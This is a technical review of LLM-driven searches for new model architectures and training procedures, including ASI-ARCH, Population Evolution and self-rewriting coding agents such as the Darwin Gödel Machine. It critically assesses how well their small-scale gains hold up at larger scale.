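Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The product Sₜ₋₁kₜ is the value that the matrix currently returns for this key. DeltaNet compares it with the new value and corrects a fraction βₜ of the difference.

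Language models fill three roles in the search. The Researcher reads the results of earlier candidates, then writes a short motivation for a new design and the code for it. One model does both jobs because a separate programmer who saw only the motivation might build something else. The Engineer trains and tests the candidate. If the code crashes, the Engineer gets the error log and has to fix the code, so that a good idea isn't rejected because of a typing mistake. The Analyser then compares the results with those of the candidate's parent and siblings, which differ from it by only a few changes, and writes a report on what seems to have helped or hurt.

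The system also uses the report to search a store of human knowledge. Liu and colleagues chose nearly 100 papers on linear attention and had a language model extract one to three entries from each, describing a problem, the proposed solution and its historical context. If the Analyser finds that a candidate loses information from distant text, for example, the system retrieves entries about that problem for the next round.

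Parents come from a pool of the 50 highest-scoring candidates so far. The program picks one of the top ten at random for the Researcher to modify, and four from positions 11 to 50 as examples. It leaves the pool unchanged for the first 200 experiments, to keep the search from settling early on variations of one success, and then updates it after every 50 new candidates. The Primer search removed its oldest candidate at every step, but ASI-ARCH keeps a candidate in the pool until 50 others beat it, so a candidate that scored well by luck can influence the search for a long time.

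### A fitness score with a judge in it

The fitness of a candidate is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

Fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + J]

The first two measure the improvement over DeltaNet in training loss and in average benchmark accuracy. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is 0.5 when there is no improvement and levels off towards 1 as the improvement grows. J is a score from 1 to 10 that another language model gives the design for its novelty, complexity and efficiency as well as its results. DeltaNet's score is fixed at 5 and that of Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, at 10.

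Suppose x is the improvement in percent divided by 2 (a scale invented for this example) and J rescales the judge's marks so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. A candidate that lowers the loss by 4 percent, raises benchmark accuracy by 2 percent and gets a 7 from the judge has a fitness of (0.881 + 0.731 + 0.667)/3 = 0.760. DeltaNet, compared with itself and given a 5 by the judge, would get (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.444)/3 = 0.481.

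On the same scale, each further improvement in loss adds less to fitness than the one before:

| Reduction in loss | Added fitness |
|---|---|
| From 0 to 2 percent | 0.077 |
| From 2 to 4 percent | 0.050 |
| From 4 to 6 percent | 0.024 |
| From 6 to 8 percent | 0.010 |

One extra mark from the judge always adds 0.037. Early in the search, a 2 percent reduction in loss counts for twice as much as one mark. Once the leading candidates are 4 percent better than DeltaNet, the same reduction counts for less than one mark. Late in the search, the judge's marks therefore have more influence on which designs become parents, as long as those marks still differ between candidates.

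Liu and colleagues chose the sigmoid to amplify small gains and to stop any one measurement from dominating. They added the judge because a search guided only by numbers may raise them without producing a better architecture. But the judge's mark is also a number that the search can raise, and a model that rewards novelty may give high marks to designs that only look new. Since the mark also depends partly on the candidate's results, it isn't an independent check on them.

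### Checks for repeated ideas and leaked text

Before training, ASI-ARCH compares each new motivation with the five most similar ones in its records. A language model decides whether the proposal is really different, and if it isn't, the Researcher has to rewrite it. The rewrite instructions suggest looking for ideas in fields such as topology, neuroscience and thermodynamics.

Another model then reads the code. It checks that no position can use information from later tokens, that the computation needed to process a text grows more slowly than the square of its length, and that the code works for any batch size. Its instructions are to be strict on these points and lenient towards unusual ideas.

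During training, the program monitors the loss and the running time. It stops candidates that take two or three times as long as the others. It also stops any candidate whose loss is more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, because a loss that low is often a sign that the model can see later text it is supposed to predict. For the small models in the search, the limit is about 4.12, compared with DeltaNet's 4.57.

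This limit catches only large leaks. The lowest loss among the designs that Liu and colleagues kept in 2025 was 4.31, 6 percent below DeltaNet's. A design whose partial leak lowered its loss by 5 percent would therefore have looked like one of the best in the search, and catching it would have depended on the code check. Running the network is a more direct test than reading its code. If changing a token changes the output at any earlier position, the network has a leak.

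### From 1,773 small models to five large ones

The search trained models of about 20 million weights on one billion tokens each. It used about 10,000 GPU-hours, or fewer than six per candidate. The two versions of the paper agree on this stage but differ on what followed.

| Stage | July 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments at 20 million weights | 1,773 | 1,773 |
| Candidates that passed | 1,350 | 1,350 |
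| Retested at 340 million weights | about 400 | about 150 |
| Retained | 106 | 105 |
| Chosen for final training | 5, at 340 million weights | 5, at 1.3 billion weights |

To pass, a candidate had to beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmark accuracy, and 76 percent did, a high rate for new architectures. But the test was not demanding. The program used only 500 questions from each benchmark, which gives the average a standard error of almost a point, so a candidate exactly as good as DeltaNet had about an even chance of passing on accuracy. The filter may also have let through designs that failed the test, since the 2025 list of retained designs includes SpectralContextMixer, whose small version had a loss of 5.15 and slightly lower accuracy than DeltaNet.

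Some of the improvement may also come from size. The Primer search resized every candidate to nearly the same number of weights, but Liu and colleagues set no explicit size limit during their search. Most of their candidates had between 400 and 600 million weights, apparently in the configuration that gives DeltaNet 340 million. They removed the most oversized designs before retesting, and argue that candidates did not keep growing during the search. This shows that later candidates didn't outperform earlier ones by being larger, but the later ones may still have been larger than DeltaNet.

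In the 2025 version, the five finalists trained on 15 billion tokens. The table shows the best and worst of these with three human designs. BoolQ, one of the eight tests, consists of yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Average of eight tests (%) | BoolQ (%) | Average of the other seven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 46.5 | 52.2 | 45.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 47.3 | 60.1 | 45.5 |
| Mamba2 | 47.8 | 59.2 | 46.2 |
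| AdaMultiPathGateNet (ASI-ARCH) | 48.2 | 60.5 | 46.4 |
| PathGateFusionNet (ASI-ARCH) | 48.5 | 60.6 | 46.8 |

The best evolved model was 2 points ahead of DeltaNet. More than half of that lead came from BoolQ, on which DeltaNet did little better than guessing. The five evolved models beat Mamba2, the strongest human design, by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

The revision gives a better idea of how much the search achieved. At 1.3 billion weights, the best of the five gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, while Mamba2 gained 0.34. The average gain was 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search but only 0.29 on new ones. One of the five did not beat DeltaNet's average even on the benchmarks used in the search. Some of the improvement seems to be real, but more than half of the average gain was specific to the benchmarks used to pick the winners.

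Each of these results also comes from a single training budget, so it doesn't show whether a gain will grow or shrink with more computation. For that reason, companies usually compare architectures at several budgets, according to *ArchSpace* (2026), a proposal for a public record of such experiments. The 2025 version of the ASI-ARCH paper described only one run of the search. The revision adds two reruns, but three runs are still too few to estimate well how much the outcome varies.

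### Innovation or search

The paper's title refers to a famous move that human experts had not expected, played by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier architecture searches could only choose among building blocks that people had defined, and that ASI-ARCH moves "from automated optimization to automated innovation".

The grammar behind EvoDeNSS allowed only layers from a fixed list, whereas a language model can write any operation that code can express. It can therefore propose arrangements that no ready-made list of layers would have contained. PathGateFusionNet, for instance, first divides the signal between a direct copy and a group of context paths, then divides the context share among short-range, long-range and DeltaNet paths.

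But people still set narrow limits on the search. The instructions require every design to be a version of DeltaNet with the same class name, inputs, outputs and method of processing text in chunks. The search changes only one kind of layer in the model. The resulting designs are also much alike. All five finalists send the signal along several parallel paths and mix them with learned gates, and most names on the 2025 list contain "Gate", "Fusion" or "Router". Gates and convolutions were already common in the literature that the system used.

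Liu and colleagues tried to measure where the ideas came from by having a language model classify each design's components as taken from the stored literature, suggested by the Analyser's reports or original.

| Designs | Literature (%) | Earlier experiments (%) | Original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 48.6 | 44.8 | 6.6 |
| All others | 51.9 | 37.7 | 10.4 |

About half of the ideas came from human papers, and original ideas were rarer in the successful designs. Liu and colleagues answer that human scientists also make most of their progress by building on proven techniques. They stress that ideas from earlier experiments made up a larger share in the retained designs, and conclude that breakthroughs require learning from results. But later candidates had more experiments to draw on and better parents to start from, so timing may explain both where their ideas came from and why they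 succeeded. A language model also guessed the origin of each idea, and such guesses are weak evidence.

Liu and colleagues also claim a "scaling law for scientific discovery", based on a plot in which the number of retained designs rises in a straight line with computing time. But a process with a constant chance of success would produce a straight line too. If the search had been learning to design better architectures, successes should have become more frequent. They also report that the average loss and accuracy of the top 50 designs kept improving, but the top 50 of a growing collection will tend to improve even if every candidate is an independent guess.

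A control could settle this by asking the same language model for 1,773 variations on DeltaNet, with no feedback from one to the next, and keeping the best. The 2025 version has no such control. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports similar controls for other systems. It compares an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. The first method takes independent samples from a language model and keeps the best program. It did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, without favouring the better ones. It did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six.

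How people set up the problem mattered more. On one of the nine problems, every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Then Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. The researchers call the open-endedness of such systems "confined", because the systems do not change the parts of the set-up that matter most. They did not test architecture design, where candidates take more compute to test and feedback may be more useful. ASI-ARCH still fits this description, since people chose its starting point, literature, tests and training procedure.

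ASI-ARCH therefore searches a space that is much wider than those of earlier systems and much harder to describe. Anyone could list the designs possible in EvoDeNSS by reading its grammar, but those in ASI-ARCH depend on what a language model is likely to write after reading certain papers and results. Someone who wants to predict the outcome should probably start by reading the instructions and the stored literature, then have the model propose a few hundred designs and look for what they have in common.

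### ASI-Evolve and EvoTreeNAD

ASI-Evolve, from the same group, also applies the method to training data and training algorithms. Xu and colleagues report that an evolved procedure for cleaning pretraining data raised average benchmark scores by 3.96 points, with a gain of more than 18 on MMLU. Evolved algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, beat a standard method called GRPO by up to 12.5 points on a mathematics competition. These changes affect parts of the structure that ASI-ARCH did not change, and the gains are much larger than any ASI-ARCH achieved by changing the architecture. ASI-Evolve's architecture results (1,773 rounds, 105 retained designs and a best gain of 0.97 points) match those of ASI-ARCH and should not count as a second success.

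In ASI-Evolve, the judge is optional, and users can choose between several rules for sampling parents. Xu and colleagues found that stored literature mainly speeds up the beginning of a search, while the sampling rule affects how long it keeps improving. They also solved a standard circle-packing problem in as few as 17 rounds, far fewer than competing systems. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because the stored knowledge may itself give a head start. When Gideoni and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve on that problem, it found its best known result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt.

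EvoTreeNAD provides the best evidence here that selection can improve on repeated guessing. It designs image classifiers and trains them on human labels, so it is not self-supervised, but it starts without a parent design. It keeps every candidate in a family tree and rates each branch by the average score of its best descendants, so the search can return to a branch that started badly but later produced good designs.

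Yu and colleagues ran each of four methods three times on CIFAR-10, with 100 candidates per run and the same language model throughout.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent designs | 96.71 | 96.94 |
| Always continue from the best child | 96.77 | 97.06 |
| Rate branches by all descendants | 96.32 | 96.81 |
| Rate branches by their best descendants (EvoTreeNAD) | 97.25 | 97.39 |

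The worst EvoTreeNAD run reached 97.11 percent, which was still better than the best run of every other method. But always continuing from the best child was barely better on average than independent designs, and rating branches by all their descendants was worse. Feedback clearly helped in this experiment only with the right selection rule, which partly reconciles the experiment with the results of Gideoni and colleagues.

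### A team of sixteen agents

The closest successor to ASI-ARCH tests far fewer designs and examines each more carefully. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used sixteen copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as agents and allowed them 80 rounds of research in total. Each agent had a profile from a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes. After every agent had had one turn, the system chose the next using a formula that added an agent's average recent contribution to a bonus for having had few turns.

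Two reviewers read each proposal before any training. A candidate could take at most 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2. Every candidate got the same total computation, so designs that needed more computation per token trained on less text. In ASI-ARCH, all candidates trained on the same amount of text, and a slower design was not penalized unless it was slow enough for the program to stop it.

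The fitness measure also changed. It averages the improvements in next-word prediction, common-sense questions and retrieval (finding a given piece of information in a long text). Linear models tend to be weak at retrieval, as Allen-Zhu's experiments showed, and ASI-ARCH could hardly have selected for it. Its small version of DeltaNet scored below 1 percent on three tests that require extracting facts or completing answers from a passage, so those tests were of little use for comparing candidates. The sixteen agents used models of 150 million weights and a simpler, artificial retrieval test.

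Their best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a single vector to the matrix memory. The vector contributes to every output, whatever the query. At 1.3 billion weights, the design beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every test category. When the team repeated the search with next-word prediction as the only goal, the improvements carried over less consistently to the other tests. Searches without the profiles stopped improving early, which suggests that sixteen copies of one model with the same instructions tend to propose similar changes.

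## Carrying evolved designs from small training runs to large ones

Most searches so far have scored their candidates in small or short training runs because full ones cost too much. The results are useful only if the designs that do best in these runs also do best in full ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that experiments with small models can't establish this by themselves, so checking requires training larger ones. ASI-ARCH did this for a few finalists after its search ended. Two experiments from October 2026 examined the move to larger training runs in more detail. One kept the model the same size and trained it on up to 50 times as much text, and the other made the model more than eight times larger.

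### Population Evolution: five searches on slices of the data

*Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Population Evolution, a method from Meta, and RMD-Bench, a set of five kinds of task for testing such methods. In the language-model task, the goal is to improve a model with 185 million weights, whose full training uses about 97 billion tokens of web text. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proposes the changes. It can alter the architecture, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), but not the data, the number of training steps or the tests. Next-word prediction trains the weights, and fitness is the average accuracy on seven standard tests.

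Population Evolution runs five searches side by side on small slices of the text, rather than training every candidate in full. Two searches use slices containing 2 percent of the text, and three use slices containing 5 percent. Each search keeps its own collection of parents, but the searches share results through what Peng and colleagues call replay. When a change works on its own slice, the program applies it to the original model for each of the other four slices and trains those models from scratch. All the results, including failures, go into a shared record. Before each new proposal, GPT-5.5 receives a summary of up to ten changes from its own search, six changes from other searches that worked on its slice, and six that did not.

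A change has to pass four stages. The gains are relative, so an increase in accuracy from 40 to 40.8 percent is a 2 percent gain.

| Stage | Share of the text | Training steps | Gain required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own slice | 2 or 5% | 694 or 1,750 | 2% |
| The other four slices | 2 or 5% | 694 or 1,750 | 1% on at least two |
| Two intermediate runs | about 10% | 3,470 | 2% on both |
| Full training | 100% | 34,700 | 1% |

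Each 2 percent slice lies inside one of the 5 percent slices, so some replays partly reuse the same text. This makes the replay stage less strict than it looks. One of the intermediate runs is a better check because it shares no text with any slice.

The proposer sees results from the slices and the intermediate runs but never from full training. Peng and colleagues withheld the full-scale scores so that a few early successes would not push all five searches towards similar designs. This also makes full training a fairer test, since the proposer can't tailor its changes to the full-scale scores. But the test isn't fully independent, because the same seven benchmarks also determine fitness on the slices.

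### How many designs survived full training

Peng and colleagues compared Population Evolution with five direct searches that used the same total computation.

| | Population Evolution | Direct search |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in each of the five searches | 100 | 14 |
| Attempts at full training | 39 | 70 |
| Designs that gained at least 0.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Designs that gained at least 1% | 13 | 0 |
| Designs that gained at least 2% | 3 | 0 |
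| Best gain | 2.48% | 0.92% |

The best gain raised accuracy from 40.25 to 41.25 percent. Population Evolution clearly found more designs that worked, but most gains shrank in full training. All 39 designs had gained at least 2 percent in both intermediate runs, but only three of the 34 that produced a score in full training kept a gain that large. A run on a tenth of the text was therefore useful for choosing designs but predicted the size of their gains poorly.

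Judging by the number of training steps, all 500 screening trials on the slices took about as much compute as 19 full runs. The 39 full runs that followed therefore probably took more than half of the compute budget.

The best design averages the model's weights over roughly the last fifth of training, a known way to smooth out the fluctuations of the final steps, and leaves the network's layers unchanged. An earlier search on a 2 percent slice had produced a version of this idea, which gained 1.43 percent when replayed on a 5 percent slice. The search on that larger slice then produced a design that starts averaging a little over halfway through training. It gained 3.30 percent on the slice but only 0.90 percent in full training. The same search produced the best design thirty proposals later. That design did 1.17 percent worse than its direct parent on the slice but 0.28 percent better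 in full training. The difference in full training is small enough to be chance, but if it is real, the slice ranked the two designs in the wrong order.

The other successful designs adjusted the optimiser's updates or how the model encodes word order. None of the 13 introduced a new kind of layer.

The method did even better on a model with 646 million trainable weights that answers questions about images. Fitness was the next-token loss on held-out examples. The best design lowered this loss by 8.78 percent, compared with 5.05 percent for direct search, and 57 of 61 designs passed the final stage, compared with 12 of 100. The other four produced no score, so every design that finished also passed. One likely reason is that a loss averaged over many tokens varies less by chance than accuracy on seven tests, which makes early screening more reliable.

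Part of the gain in both tasks may come from a weak starting point. Peng and colleagues tuned the original model's training settings for each slice, but lacked the resources to do so for full training. The learning rate they set for full training was less than half the rates that tuning had selected for the language-model slices, and less than a quarter of those for the image-model slices. Longer runs often need a lower rate, but changes to the optimiser or schedule may have partly made up for a bad choice. This affects both methods equally, so it weakens the claim that the designs are good more than the claim that staged search finds more of them.

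It is also unclear how much the sharing helped, because the direct searches lacked the slices and the screening as well as the shared record. Peng and colleagues did compare searches with and without sharing on another RMD-Bench task, which ranks items for recommendation. The best gains on five datasets averaged 8.97 percent with sharing and 7.01 percent without, but leaving out one dataset reverses the order. One ranking design also gained 10.66 percent when replayed on another dataset and then lost 0.79 percent at larger scale. Each comparison rests on a single complete run of each method, understandably, since a language-model run takes thousands of GPU-hours.

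### Reinforcement-learning rules that stopped working

Population Evolution failed to produce a lasting improvement in reinforcement learning for models that learn to write programs. The task was to improve GRPO, the standard method that ASI-Evolve also tried to beat. GPT-5.5 could change the loss and the rule for choosing which attempts a model learns from.

The searches trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 15 steps and tested it on 408 problems. The best evolved rule raised the score by 32.35 percent, from about 11 problems solved to 15. The five searches differed only in their random seed, so replay could show whether a rule depended on one lucky seed but not whether it would work on other tasks.

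Twelve rules advanced to a test that used a 3-billion-weight model, 50 training steps and 423 different problems. Two passed, and the better one gained 6.64 percent. Peng and colleagues then retrained the model with these rules and tested it on 632 problems that no earlier stage had used. Over three runs, the model solved an average of 147 problems (23.26 percent) when trained with unmodified GRPO, 146 (23.10 percent) with the best rule from Population Evolution and 145 (22.94 percent) with the best rule from searches without sharing.

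These differences are too small to show that the evolved rules did harm, but the gain had disappeared. Scale can't explain this, because the model and the length of training were the same as in the test with 423 problems. Selection is a more likely explanation, because a search that tries hundreds of rules and keeps those that solve a few extra problems will keep some that were only lucky. A larger training run doesn't remove that luck if its results are also used to pick the winner, so the final test needs problems that weren't used in the selection.

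### Context-First DeltaNet: a second memory

Liu, An and colleagues organised sixteen research agents as a team. The team's winning design, Context-First DeltaNet, faced a different test of scale because it had to carry over from 150 million weights to 1.3 billion.

The agents started from a design that *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) had introduced in May. Like DeltaNet, it stores values in a matrix and corrects them as new tokens arrive. It uses separate gates to control how much old content to erase and how much new content to write, where earlier versions used a single gate for both.

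The vector that Context-First DeltaNet adds to every answer works rather like the intercept of a regression line. It can hold what the stored values have in common, so the matrix can store just their differences.

The two memories predict each new value together, and the model corrects the vector first. If δ is their joint error, the error left for the matrix is

δ_rem = (1 − s)δ, where s = c²β/κ

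Here c is the learned weight of the vector, β is the average strength of the erase gate and κ is a scaling factor close to 1. Suppose the joint prediction is too low by 10 and s is 0.1. Updating the vector reduces the error to 9, and the matrix then learns from this remaining error. In the actual model, s starts below 0.01 and can't rise above about 0.16, so the vector corrects only a small part of each error. But the vector doesn't fade over time as the matrix does, so its corrections can build up over a long text.

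Four agents contributed to this design. One added the vector, another let the model learn a reference point for the keys, and a third introduced the scaling factor. The next version corrected the matrix before the vector, which improved next-word prediction but made common-sense reasoning and retrieval worse. An agent with a profile in predictive representations then reversed the order and produced the winning design. A search that scored only next-word prediction would have ranked the matrix-first version above its predecessor without detecting the losses in reasoning and retrieval.

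The table shows how Context-First DeltaNet differed from Gated DeltaNet-2 at each size. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Test | Change at 150 million weights | Change at 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | −3.1% | −1.9% |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | −4.4% | −1.6% |
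| Common-sense questions | −0.3 points | +1.9 points |
| Retrieval from artificial text | +4.0 points | +0.4 points |
| Retrieval from real text | not tested | +0.9 points |

The design kept its lead at the larger size, but the small-scale results did not predict which tasks it would do better on. At 150 million weights, its clearest advantage was in retrieval from artificial text, which had almost disappeared at 1.3 billion. Common-sense accuracy went from a slight loss to the largest gain. More than 40 percent of that gain came from BoolQ, the yes-or-no test that also accounted for much of ASI-ARCH's lead. Gated DeltaNet-2 did unusually badly on BoolQ, while the older Gated DeltaNet scored about as well as the new design.

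Liu and colleagues trained each model once, on about 87 billion tokens for the two designs in the table. At close to this scale, Allen-Zhu found that carefully tuned architectures often differed less from each other than runs of the same architecture with different random seeds did. The smaller gains in the table may therefore be due to chance. The lower perplexity on both texts is better evidence, since it appeared at both sizes.

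Allen-Zhu's larger experiments also show that the gain from a better memory can depend on the rest of the network. Without Canon layers, an improved version of Gated DeltaNet scored up to 1.1 points higher than a simpler linear model on standard tests, but the gap was at most 0.3 points when both models had these layers. The comparison between Context-First DeltaNet and its parent would be worth repeating with Canon layers added to both.

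Training settings are another source of error in small runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried many random settings at several model sizes. At 4 million weights, 7.9 percent of the settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. After thorough tuning, the arrangement of normalisation layers that large Transformers now use also performed best in small models. This tuning took at least 128 training runs for each design at each size. The sixteen agents tested all 63 candidates with the same optimiser settings, so some good designs may have lost because the settings did not suit them. Tuning each candidate as thoroughly would have taken about 8,000 runs.

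### Searching for better next-word prediction alone

Liu and colleagues ran one search with next-word prediction as the only goal, measured by the average loss on WikiText and LAMBADA. They used the same agents, agent profiles and budget as in the other search. The table compares the winners of both searches with the starting design, all at 150 million weights.

| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Prediction only | All three goals |
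|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 34.93 | 34.59 | 33.84 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 54.74 | 46.40 | 52.33 |
| Common-sense questions (%) | 43.60 | 42.25 | 43.29 |
| Retrieval from artificial text (%) | 25.79 | 26.73 | 29.76 |

The search for better prediction lowered LAMBADA perplexity, which its fitness measure rewarded, by 15 percent. But WikiText perplexity fell by only 1 percent, retrieval improved by less than a point, and common-sense accuracy dropped below the starting design's. The search with three goals improved LAMBADA perplexity less but did better on the other three measures. Liu and colleagues conclude that improvements from the prediction-only search transfer less consistently. This conclusion covers only transfer to other tests, because they did not train that search's winning design at 1.3 billion weights.

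The averages make the evidence look stronger than it is. BoolQ accounts for about 0.85 of the 1.04 points that separate the two winners on common-sense questions. On the simplest of the four retrieval tasks, the prediction-only design was better at every text length. Each kind of search was run only once. "Less consistently" is a fair description, but the experiment doesn't show that prediction-only search generally produces worse models.

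There is good reason to expect the problem, though, because perplexity averages over every token, and only a few tokens in a text test a particular ability. In a text of 1,000 tokens, for example, just one might require retrieval, such as a date mentioned much earlier. A new design that raises the probability of that token from 0.001 to 0.5 lowers perplexity by only about 0.6 percent. A second design that makes every token 1 percent more probable lowers perplexity by about 1 percent, so a search that ranks designs by perplexity would keep the second one, even though it still almost never gets the date right.

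Lourie and colleagues take a more favourable view of loss as a measure. They rely on earlier findings that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their pretraining loss is equal, even if their architectures differ. Their comparison of two Transformer designs is consistent with those findings. The prediction-only search doesn't directly contradict them, because it measured fitness on two outside texts rather than on the pretraining data. Allen-Zhu's linear models are harder to reconcile with them, because these models were worse at recall than Transformers even when the two scored equally on standard benchmarks. A self-supervised loss is probably a safer fitness measure when all candidates store information in the same way than when the search is redesigning the memory itself.

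Adding a retrieval test to the fitness score helps only if the test resembles real use. To save time, the sixteen agents' search gave the model the first token of each answer, then tested whether it could predict each remaining token from the correct tokens before it. On one task with 4,096 tokens of text, the small Context-First DeltaNet passed this test 98.44 percent of the time, but when it had to write the whole answer itself, it succeeded only 1 percent of the time. Judging from the published scores, about three-quarters of its lead in fitness came from this easier test. At 1.3 billion weights, the same design wrote the correct answer 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for Gated DeltaNet-2.

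## Systems that edit themselves: agents that rewrite their code and networks changed during training

In the searches described so far, the system that proposed the changes stayed the same. GPT-5.5 rewrote training procedures for other models, and the sixteen research agents redesigned a small language model that took no part in the research. Two newer kinds of system come closer to changing their own structure. In the first, a coding agent rewrites the program it runs on. In the second, an agent adds layers to a neural network during training, and in one experiment a language model did this to itself.

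### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. In practice, such proofs can't be obtained. For example, a new tool for searching code might help a coding agent or confuse it, and the only way to find out is to try it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a test and keeps a growing archive of agents to build on.

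The system starts with one coding agent, a language model in a simple scaffold with two tools: one runs commands, and the other displays and replaces whole files. In each round, a selection program picks an agent from the archive to be the parent of one new agent. The parent reads the logs of its own test run and proposes one new feature. It then receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task, with its own code as the program to change. The new agent joins the archive only if it runs and can still edit code, because otherwise it could never produce a successor. It can join even if it scores worse than its parent.

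Selection favours agents that score well and have few working children, but every agent has some chance of being picked. In a simplified version, an agent's weight would be its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50 percent of the tasks and has four children would have a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 30 percent and has no children would have a weight of 0.30. The program would therefore pick the weaker agent three times as often.

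Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, agents fix problems in existing Python programs, and on Polyglot, they write solutions in several programming languages. As in the Primer search, weak candidates got only a short test. On SWE-bench, every new agent tried 10 tasks, those that could still edit code tried 50 more, and the best tried 200 in total.

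The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The last four rows test the evolved agents with a different language model or on the benchmark their search did not use.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0 | 33.0 |
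| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The starting agent did equally well on the 50 Polyglot tasks and on the full set, so the 50 were probably not easier. The best evolved agent scored 7 points lower on the full set than on the 50, most likely because the search had picked it for its score on those 50. It still beat the starting agent by 16 points on the full set. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved there, but evolving on Polyglot produced a much smaller gain on SWE-bench.

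The useful changes were ones a human programmer might make. The evolved agents could view a file by line number and replace a single piece of text in it. They also made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account and had a language model choose the best result. These changes do not depend on a particular model, which is probably why they also helped o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

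Two ablations tested the design. In the first, the original agent wrote every modification, so the agents got better at their tasks but the editor did not improve. Progress was good at first and then levelled off. In the second, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made all later improvements harder. With the archive, the full system could return to another agent or continue from a poor one. The ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent include two that scored below their own parents.

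The first ablation matters more here because it suggests that the rewritten agents were also better at rewriting their own code. Zhang and colleagues had assumed this would happen, since changing the scaffold is itself a coding task. But a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, so it would take a long time to measure how much such comparisons vary by chance.

Much of the system stayed fixed. The language model's weights never changed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the editing throughout. The agents also could not change the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive. Self-supervised learning comes in only through the language model's pretraining, and the search discovered only code around that model. In principle, the agents could rewrite the model's training script, but Zhang and colleagues left this for later because of the cost.

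### What the successors changed

*Hyperagents* (2026) puts two agents in one program, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that produces new versions of the program. The meta agent can rewrite the whole program, including itself, so the procedure for making changes can also evolve. This matters most outside programming. A coding agent that gets better at its job probably also gets better at editing itself, but an agent that gets better at judging essays needs its editing improved separately. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive.

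Another successor, HGM, changed how parents are selected. An agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants, so HGM counts the successes and failures of an agent's whole branch when selecting which agent to modify next. A similar rule did worst in the EvoTreeNAD experiment, but that result may not hold for coding agents because the experiment tested the design of image classifiers.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses HGM's selection rule and keeps the language model fixed, so the agents rewrite only their scaffold, as in the first system. An agent in the earlier systems usually studied one failed attempt at one task. Here, it can also compare its own attempts at two tasks, or compare its attempt with that of an agent from another branch on the same task. The second comparison serves as crossover, but the agent does not copy the other's code. It has to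 work out what the other did better and add that ability to its own program.

Comparing failed tasks could help an agent find which part of its scaffold to repair. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An agent that picks a part at random has a 1 in 5 chance of choosing correctly. If a second task failed because of the same fault and shares only two of these parts with the first, the chance rises to 1 in 2. If the failures had different causes, the comparison would point to the wrong parts. The published proof that comparison helps assumes that the evidence does not mislead in this way.

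Evolving the scaffold raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 percent. The same scaffold reached 96.9 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Better code around a model can therefore greatly improve its results, and tests in one scaffold may poorly predict what the model can do in another.

### Adding a layer without disturbing the network

All these changes lie outside the neural network. In doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), a coding agent changes the network itself. The agent examines the network's internal activity during training, looks for something the network fails to learn, and can change the data, the objective, the rule for updating weights or the architecture. Its most unusual changes are code layers, short programs that it writes and inserts among the ordinary layers.

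Some layers are programs because gradient descent often finds shortcuts that work only on inputs similar to the training data, whereas a program applies the same rule to every input. A few lines of code can add numbers of any length, but a network trained only on short numbers may fail on long ones. Nobody can write a short program for all the loose statistical patterns in language, so gradient descent still trains the rest of the network. It also adjusts how much the network relies on each code layer.

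An untrained layer in the middle of a working network would normally replace useful numbers with noise. Researchers have known ways around this since Net2Net, an earlier method that inserts layers whose output at first equals their input. Khemais (2026), in *Exact Network Surgery*, analyses a version that uses a gate:

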